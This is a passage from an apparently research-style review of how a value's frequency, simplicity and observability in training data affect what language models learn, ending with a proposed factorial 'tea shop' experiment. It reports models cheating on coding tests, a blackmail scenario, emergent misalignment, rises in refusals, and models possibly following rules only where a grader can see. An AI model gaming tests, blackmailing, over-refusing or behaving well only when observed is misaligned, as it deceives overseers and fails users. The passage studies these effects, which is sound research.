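As in the cheese experiment, the middle column shows that the earlier documents determine which motive the model learns when the samples are ambiguous. But 164 samples that favoured the other motive were enough to override the charter's influence. Similarly small numbers were enough in the RoBERTa and poisoning experiments, although the tasks have little in common. The result also shows that asking a model about its values can be misleading, because after the 164 samples the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

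Rules that nobody demonstrated were harder to instil. In another experiment, the sample decisions all followed the charter, but two of its seven rules never came up in them. Documents about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers also replaced the documents' demonstrations of those rules with descriptions. A value that a model has only seen described therefore seems much weaker than one it has seen demonstrated.

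Baines and colleagues then replaced the supervised samples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous decisions, using a different Gemma model. With supervised samples, the model trained on charter documents had a 34 percent advantage over a control model in following the charter. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the advantage was 8 percent, and both models mostly chose profit. When the models reasoned in writing, the one trained on the charter documents sometimes quoted the charter but then chose the profitable ship. Comparing prices may be easier than checking seven rules, but the researchers didn't measure how simple either motive was. They also caution that developers' midtraining may differ from theirs.

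### How far do the documents reach?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result for a different kind of document. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories, articles and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI behaves badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then received OpenAI's training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

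On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the copy that had read about bad behaviour did worst, as expected. On more realistic conversations, those two copies scored similarly in five of seven evaluations, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither kind of document. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. In one evaluation of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad behaviour came out ahead. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may make the subject more prominent to the model, which might help it learn from later training.

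Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's result. Anthropic followed its documents with conversations that demonstrated the same values, and found that the documents alone had far less effect. OpenAI followed its documents with mathematics and code, which didn't involve the values. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were stories about AIs while Anthropic's discussed principles and the reasons for them. The results agree on the most similar tests. In OpenAI's blackmail scenario, which belongs to the same family as Anthropic's email agent scenario, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad behaviour. OpenAI also notes that it tried only one collection of documents and that 340 million tokens per copy may be too few.

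### Rewarding the values directly

Reinforcement learning weakened the midtrained values in the shipping experiment, where the reward didn't depend on them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tied the reward to the values they were training. They replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 subjects, including health, law and engineering, and a grader scored each reply against written criteria for the trait. The comparison model was trained on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing.

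| What replaced the 5 percent | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|
| All traits, all subjects | Better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations |
| Health conversations only | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| All subjects except health and science | Gains on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Same conversations, rewarded for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

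The average gain in the first row was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the 53 evaluations improved significantly and three got significantly worse. In the health-only group, the model cheated less on coding tasks whose tests were impossible to pass honestly. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though the replaced share of its training data contained only health conversations.

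The last row of the table is the most useful control for questions about frequency. The model saw the same situations equally often, but the values no longer determined the reward, and the gains disappeared. With the original reward, seven of those ten evaluations had improved significantly. Counting the conversations in which honesty comes up would therefore have overstated its frequency. The control is less informative about observability, because both graders could read the whole reply and differed in what they looked for.

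More frequent refusals explain part of the change in behaviour. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, against 13.2 percent for the comparison model. But on prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the trained model still improved by an average of 3.6 points, less than its overall average gain.

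Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. Scores on questions about the model's goals and attitudes fell by 0.46 in a model that hadn't had the reinforcement learning and by only 0.07 in the one trained on the traits. This doesn't show that the traits protected the second model, since any reinforcement learning might have done so. OpenAI was also testing its own method, partly with internal evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

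OpenAI found broad gains where Liu and colleagues found a mixture of gains and losses, partly because their tests differ. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, two values from the same list conflict, so a reply that follows one more closely usually follows the other less, and training can't raise all 66 scores at once. OpenAI's evaluations mostly score good behaviour against bad, and a model can improve on all of them together. A model could therefore become less deceptive in general and still become less tactful when tact and candour conflict. OpenAI also trained all 15 traits together, even in the health-only group, so its results don't show which trait, such as truthfulness or fairness, caused most of the generalisation.

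## How could all three properties be varied in one study?

No published study appears to have varied a value's frequency, simplicity and observability independently in a language model, although a few come close. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. This kept correct and wrong solutions equally frequent while Krestnikov varied the kind of error. Models with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59 percent of the probability when the errors were random, but only about 49 percent when every error followed one consistent false rule. This nearly tests simplicity at a fixed frequency. It does not test observability, because the models only learned to predict the text and there was no grader who could miss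 a violation.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) tests 12 factors on 23 language models, including oversight of the model's actions, but it varies the situations given to trained models, not their training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a training experiment that would vary the stakes of a task separately from the stakes of behaving properly while doing it. Combining the results of separate experiments wouldn't replace a study that varies all three properties, because separate experiments use different models and tasks and can't show whether the effect of one property depends on another.

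### Two rules for a tea shop

As an illustration, suppose an assistant in an imaginary tea shop has to recommend one of two tins. Each tin has a stamp on its lid and another on its side, each showing a sun or a moon. It also has an upper and a lower ribbon, each green or white. The simple stamp rule is "recommend the tin with a sun on the lid", and the complex one is "recommend the tin whose two stamps match". The simple ribbon rule is "recommend the tin with a green upper ribbon", and the complex one is "recommend the tin whose two ribbons match".

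The researcher varies the three properties of a target rule and keeps those of a comparison rule the same in every run. The model trains on 2,000 pairs of answers, and a grading program marks the better answer in each pair. Either 100 or 1,000 pairs teach the target rule, 300 teach the simple version of the comparison rule, and the rest contrast good spelling with bad.

Suppose the stamp rule is the target. In the pairs that teach it, the two tins have identical ribbons, so the ribbon rule favours neither. The tins have the same side stamp but different lid stamps. If both side stamps show a moon, the simple version favours the tin with a sun on its lid, while the complex version favours the tin with a moon on its lid. If both side stamps show a sun, both versions favour the same tin. The researcher can therefore use the same questions for both versions and change only the marks.

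To vary observability, she reuses the five code letters from the earlier matched design and prepares five times as many target pairs as training needs. In the visible condition, the grader can check every target pair, and a program keeps a random fifth of the marks. In the hidden condition, the grader can check only the target pairs with the letter K. The comparison and spelling pairs carry all five letters.

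| Property of the target rule | Low | High | What stays fixed | Manipulation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 marked pairs | 1,000 marked pairs | Total pairs, training steps and loss weight per pair | A program counts the pairs that each rule decides in the final training file |
| Simplicity | Two markings must match | One marking decides | The questions and the number of marks | Fresh copies of the model train on each version alone, and the researcher counts the pairs they need |
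| Observability | The grader can check one letter in five | The grader can check every letter | The number of marks used in training | Another grader with the full answer key measures what share of violations the first could notice |

Setting each of the three properties high or low gives eight combinations. Moving from low to high frequency increases both the number of examples of the target rule and their share of the training set, which rises from 5 to 50 percent, so this design can't separate the effect of number from the effect of share.

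### Checking what else changed

The language of the questions also has to stay the same, because *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that the complexity of the training sentences determines which of two grammar rules a model learns. In the tea shop, the simple and complex versions use identical questions, so language can't explain a difference between them.

Changing a rule's complexity can also change the number of possible wrong answers. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, the errors followed either one false rule or two. Two false rules produce two different wrong answers, and a model that divides its probability between them gives each one less. Models rated the correct solution above a sampled wrong one on 47 percent of problems with one false rule and 79 percent with two, which looked like evidence that models prefer truth when errors are harder to predict. When Krestnikov added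 the wrong answers' probabilities together, the correct solution's share was 48 percent in both cases, so the experiment no longer supported that claim. Tea-shop questions avoid this problem because they always offer two tins.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, also checked whether their edits damaged unrelated skills. They trained small language models on children's stories and changed how often the pronoun after a girl's name was "she". At one level of editing, two of the unrelated skills got worse in two of three seeds, so they didn't count the result at that level, following a rule they had set in advance. In the tea shop, spelling could serve as the unrelated skill.

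In the conflict test, the stamps favour one tin and the ribbons favour the other. The preference score is the share of questions on which the model follows the target rule. The researcher calculates it from the four letters that the grader can't check in the hidden condition, and reports the fifth letter separately. She also needs questions with that fifth letter where only the target rule determines the answer. A model that fails those hasn't learned the rule, so its low preference score is weak evidence of which rule it prefers.

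### Swapping the rules

The stamp rule is the target in five of the ten seeds for each combination, and the ribbon rule in the other five. If the stamp rule were always the target, a high score might only show that models notice stamps more easily than ribbons. With the even split, a built-in preference for stamps of 0.10 on the preference score would raise the score in half of the runs and lower it equally in the other half, so it would cancel in the average.

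The preference still adds to the spread between runs unless the analysis accounts for it. If the scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.15, ignoring which rule was the target increases this to 0.18. Swapping also doesn't remove a difference that affects only one version, for example if matching ribbons were much harder to recognise than matching stamps. The researcher can detect this by estimating the effect of simplicity separately for each target.

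The colours and symbols could also affect the results. Language models are trained on a lot of text about green tea, so a green ribbon might have an advantage. For each of the ten seeds, the researcher can choose at random whether sun or moon counts as right and whether green or white does. She then uses the same ten choices in all eight combinations.

### What 80 runs can show

Ten seeds for each of eight combinations make 80 training runs. To estimate the average effect of frequency, called its main effect, the researcher compares the 40 runs with high frequency to the 40 with low frequency. An interaction measures how much the effect of frequency depends on another property, such as observability. She finds the effect of frequency in the visible condition, finds it again in the hidden condition, and subtracts one from the other. That calculation uses four groups of 20 runs. With a standard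 deviation of 0.15 between seeds, the standard errors are

$$\text{main effect: }0.15\sqrt{\tfrac1{40}+\tfrac1{40}}\approx0.034,\qquad \text{interaction: }0.15\sqrt{\tfrac4{20}}\approx0.067$$

A true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is about 0.09 for a main effect, 0.19 for a two-way interaction and 0.38 for a three-way interaction, which compares groups of only ten runs and has a standard error of 0.134. Reducing the standard error of a two-way interaction to 0.034 would take 320 runs.

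The combined design is efficient because every run contributes to every comparison. Training 20 models with all three properties low and 20 more for each property raised alone would also take 80 runs, but each effect would have a standard error of 0.047, and the researcher would learn nothing about interactions.

The figure of 0.15 is an assumption, which she should check in a pilot with repeated seeds. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model. Its first estimate of the noise used one seed per combination and was based on the spread of the effects. That estimate was about six times as large as the one from repeated runs, because many of the effects were real and added to the spread.

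The tea-shop experiment produces seven estimates: three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. If none of the properties had any effect, testing each estimate at the 5 percent level would still give about a 30 percent chance of at least one false positive. The researcher should therefore decide in advance which effects are most important. Li and Sreedhar similarly recorded their predictions and thresholds before they looked at the data.

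### When frequency helps only visible values

Interactions matter because a property might have an effect only under some conditions. Here are some invented preference scores, averaged over the two levels of simplicity:

| | Violations hidden | Violations visible |
|---|---|---|
| Target rule rare | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Target rule frequent | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Frequency raises the score by 0.30 when violations are visible and has no effect when they are hidden, so its main effect is the average, 0.15. A developer who relied on that average might collect thousands more examples for a grader that can't see some violations, and get no improvement. The lack of improvement could occur if the additional marks in the hidden condition only strengthened the rule "follow the stamps when the letter is K".

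Frequency could also interact with simplicity. A model might learn the simple version from 100 pairs, so that 900 more add little, but need all 1,000 to learn the complex one. Under the Bayesian formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, disambiguating examples eventually outweigh a simple solution's advantage, which is a theoretical reason to expect this interaction.

One of Sengupta's five changes, a gate on the model's attention layers, reduced the prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change made to the basic model. Averaged over combinations with the other changes, it made almost no difference. An experimenter who had tested each change separately would have overestimated how much the gate would help in a model that combined them.

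To save computing time, Sengupta trained only 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Leaving out combinations causes aliasing, which means that some effects become impossible to tell apart. This is a serious problem with only three properties. Suppose the researcher runs only four tea-shop combinations: three with a single property high (frequency, simplicity or observability) and one with all three high. Suppose also that frequency has no effect, but a rule that is both simple and visible scores 0.30 higher than any other. Only the combination with all three high gets this gain, so the two high-frequency combinations average 0.15 more than the other two, and she would wrongly conclude that frequency helps. More seeds wouldn't correct the mistake, so she should run all eight combinations.

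### Frequency before fine-tuning

Matching the fine-tuning data doesn't equalise how often each value appeared in pretraining, and this uncontrolled exposure can far outnumber the fine-tuning examples. The main pretraining mix described in *Olmo 3* (2025) contains 5.9 trillion tokens. If a value came up once in every million tokens, it would appear about 5.9 million times in that mix, compared with at most 1,000 marked pairs in the tea shop.

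When the pretraining text is public, a researcher can try to count how often the model was exposed to something. This works fairly well for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a model is more likely to recall facts that occur often in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The relationship appeared after about 30,000 training steps and then grew stronger.

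Counts seem much less informative about concepts. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied 1,270 criteria for judging text, such as "active voice". They estimated how capable a model must be to work with each criterion, and counted how often the words in the criterion's name occurred in Dolma. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.03. They caution that the counts are crude, since common words appear for many reasons, and that Dolma stood in for the models' actual training text. Counting the word "honest" would probably be an equally poor measure of how much a model has learned about honesty.

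Another problem with choosing texts by how often they show a value is that the texts may also differ in subject or style. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) demonstrates this problem with artificial languages, where some learning curves changed when the researchers controlled a property directly instead of filtering for samples that happened to have it.

Controlling pretraining itself is a more reliable but very expensive remedy. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the text about AI systems. On questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, the ordinary model chose the misaligned one 45 percent of the time. Adding about 1 percent more text, which described AIs behaving well, reduced this to 9 percent. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for AI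 training, so eighty runs would take about 1.6 million hours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that controlled changes to training data could provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect but are rare at realistic scale because of their cost.

Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a researcher could vary exposure at that stage with much less training. But the effects of early and late exposure may not simply add up. After the same later training, a model trained on additional text about misaligned AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

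Controlling all of a model's training data takes less compute when the model is small. Li and Sreedhar used models with 11.5 million parameters. In one experiment, they changed "an" to "a" before vowels in a chosen share of cases and left the rest of the text and its length unchanged. Without any edits, the models chose correctly between "a" and "an" on 96 percent of the test items. Accuracy fell to 67 percent when half of the cases were changed and to zero when all of them were. Three unrelated skills stayed within five percentage points of their original levels.

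This controls frequency precisely, but models of this size can't act as useful assistants and may learn differently from large ones. A similar pronoun rule disappeared during training on web text in the 11.5-million-parameter models and in the smallest of a set of public models, but not in the larger public ones. Li and Sreedhar couldn't bring the rule back in their own models by adding supporting examples, even at up to three times the rate at which it survived in the children's stories. Something else in the web text apparently limited how much frequency could help.

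Factorial experiments on training text are also feasible at small scale. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trains GPT-2 small from scratch on versions of a story corpus that cross shuffled or intact word order with original or replaced words, using three seeds per condition. A researcher without the budget for pretraining could start with existing models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) provides models from six seeds for each of three network designs, all trained on the same text, with 73 checkpoints per run. Fine-tuning all six models of one design would show whether a result depends on one pretraining run, but it wouldn't change how much each model had read about a value.

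Invented rules avoid most of these problems. Pretraining data contains little about tins with suns on their lids, so exposure should be low and similar for both rules. The researcher still has to run the conflict test before fine-tuning, because even invented rules use familiar words.

### Similar values

Training on one value can also change others, which could distort a comparison between two values. Both tea-shop rules require the model to look at the markings on a tin. If 1,000 pairs about stamps also made the model more attentive to ribbons, raising the target rule's frequency would strengthen its rival too and make frequency's effect look smaller than it is.

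To detect this, the researcher can train models on the target rule alone and test whether they also begin to follow the comparison rule. With two rules, two versions of each and ten seeds, this takes another 40 runs, though the same runs can provide the simplicity check. If the rules influence each other, she can replace one with a less similar rule, such as one about the order in which the assistant describes the tins, but she would then have to repeat the check.

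A suitable pair is harder to find among real values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* left out 116 of 2,145 possible pairs because the two values' descriptions were so similar that situations in which the values conflict would have been hard to write. The similarities between persona vectors correlated at 0.84 on average across different base models and training methods, so a researcher could use these similarities to shortlist dissimilar values in one model before moving to another. She would still need training runs to confirm the choice, because persona vectors predict only part of the transfer between values.

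### Habits of the model that wrote the data

Researchers often ask one language model to write the training examples for another. The examples can pass on traits that nobody intended to teach, an effect known as subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and then have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may start naming cats as its favourite animal, although cats never appear in the data.

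According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same base model, but it can also occur between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's. So if a different model wrote the examples for each value, a researcher could mistake a trait of the model that wrote them for a property of the value, even after removing every mention of that trait.

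The explanation is still disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Repeating a few tea-shop runs with full fine-tuning would show whether the fine-tuning method affects their results, but would need more memory and computing time.

Using several models to write the examples reduces the problem. Tice and colleagues used six models to produce their synthetic documents. In the tea shop, five models could each write a complete set of examples. Each set would supply two runs per combination, one with the stamp rule as the target and one with the ribbon rule, so the total would stay at 80 runs.

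Suppose the true effect of frequency varies between writers with a standard deviation of 0.10. With one writer, the standard error of the estimated average effect across writers is about 0.105, and more seeds can't bring it below 0.10. With five writers, it falls to about 0.056. Most of the added work is preparing and checking five datasets.

For an invented rule, a program rather than a language model could instead write the examples by filling in fixed templates. But the text would be repetitive, and the trained model might learn to follow the rule only in that format.

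### Scores near the ceiling

If a model already follows a value almost all the time, further training has little room to raise the score. This can make two properties appear to interact. Suppose the higher frequency always adds 1 to the margin in favour of the target rule. A model that follows the rule on 50 percent of conflict questions then rises to 73 percent, while one that starts at 95 percent rises only to 98 percent. If models usually start near 95 percent on simple rules and near 50 percent on complex ones, frequency will seem to help complex rules much more, although it changes the margin equally for both.

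Dividing the gain by the remaining distance to 100 percent, as the transfer score in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* does, doesn't solve this problem. It reverses the interaction in the example, because the model that starts at 50 percent closes 46 percent of its gap, while the one that starts at 95 percent closes about 62 percent.

A pilot can help the researcher avoid the ceiling. She could train two models for each combination and adjust the number of comparison pairs until most scores fall between 20 and 80 percent. Each adjustment would take 16 runs, and the final results would apply to a comparison rule of that particular strength.

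She could also measure the margin directly, as Li and Sreedhar did by comparing a model's log-probabilities for "she" and "he". This measure has no ceiling, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and a change in the margin may not change behaviour. When Li and Sreedhar tried to restore the pronoun rule, the margin moved but the models didn't reliably resume following the rule. An experiment should therefore report both the margin and the model's choices.

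### Invented rules or real values?

Invented rules give the researcher more control than real values do. She knows the right answer to every question, can write a complex version with the same text, and can assume the model has had little earlier practice. Experiments with simple goals also need so little compute that she can repeat them under many conditions. Brown and Young chose a simple maze for this reason, and trained agents through 190 different sequences of tasks.

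But the values people need an assistant to have differ from an invented preference for tins with suns on them. Honesty matters because it applies to millions of situations, often requires giving something up, and is connected to other things a model has learned, such as what lying is and how assistants usually behave. These connections may make honesty easier to learn than an invented rule, or harder to change. An effect that is clear with invented rules may also be weaker in practice. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) found that an effect first isolated in synthetic data also appeared in large models, but less cleanly, partly because natural data have structure that the synthetic data lacked.

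A controlled design can use real values. Ashkinaze and colleagues paired each real value with a surface preference in their prompts, then reversed the pairing. A training experiment could do the same, but the model would still start with whatever it had learned about the value in pretraining.

A researcher could also move from invented rules to real values in stages. She could keep the same tins, pairs and marks, but first train some models on documents explaining that the sun stamp identifies farms that pay their workers fairly, and train others on equally long documents about how the shop prints its stamps. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that documents of this kind can change what a model learns from identical fine-tuning. If frequency and observability had similar effects in both groups, the results would be less likely to depend on the rule being meaningless. However, the documents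 would bring back some pretraining exposure, because every model has already been trained on text about fair pay.

The final stage would use real values, such as honesty and discretion, and vary only frequency and observability. Simplicity is the hardest property to vary with real values, because a more complicated version of honesty, such as being honest only after a greeting, is no longer the same value. With four combinations and ten seeds each, this experiment would take 40 runs. If the scores again varied by 0.15 between seeds, the interaction between frequency and observability would have a standard error of 0.095. The invented interaction of 0.30 would be large enough to detect, but one half that size probably would not.
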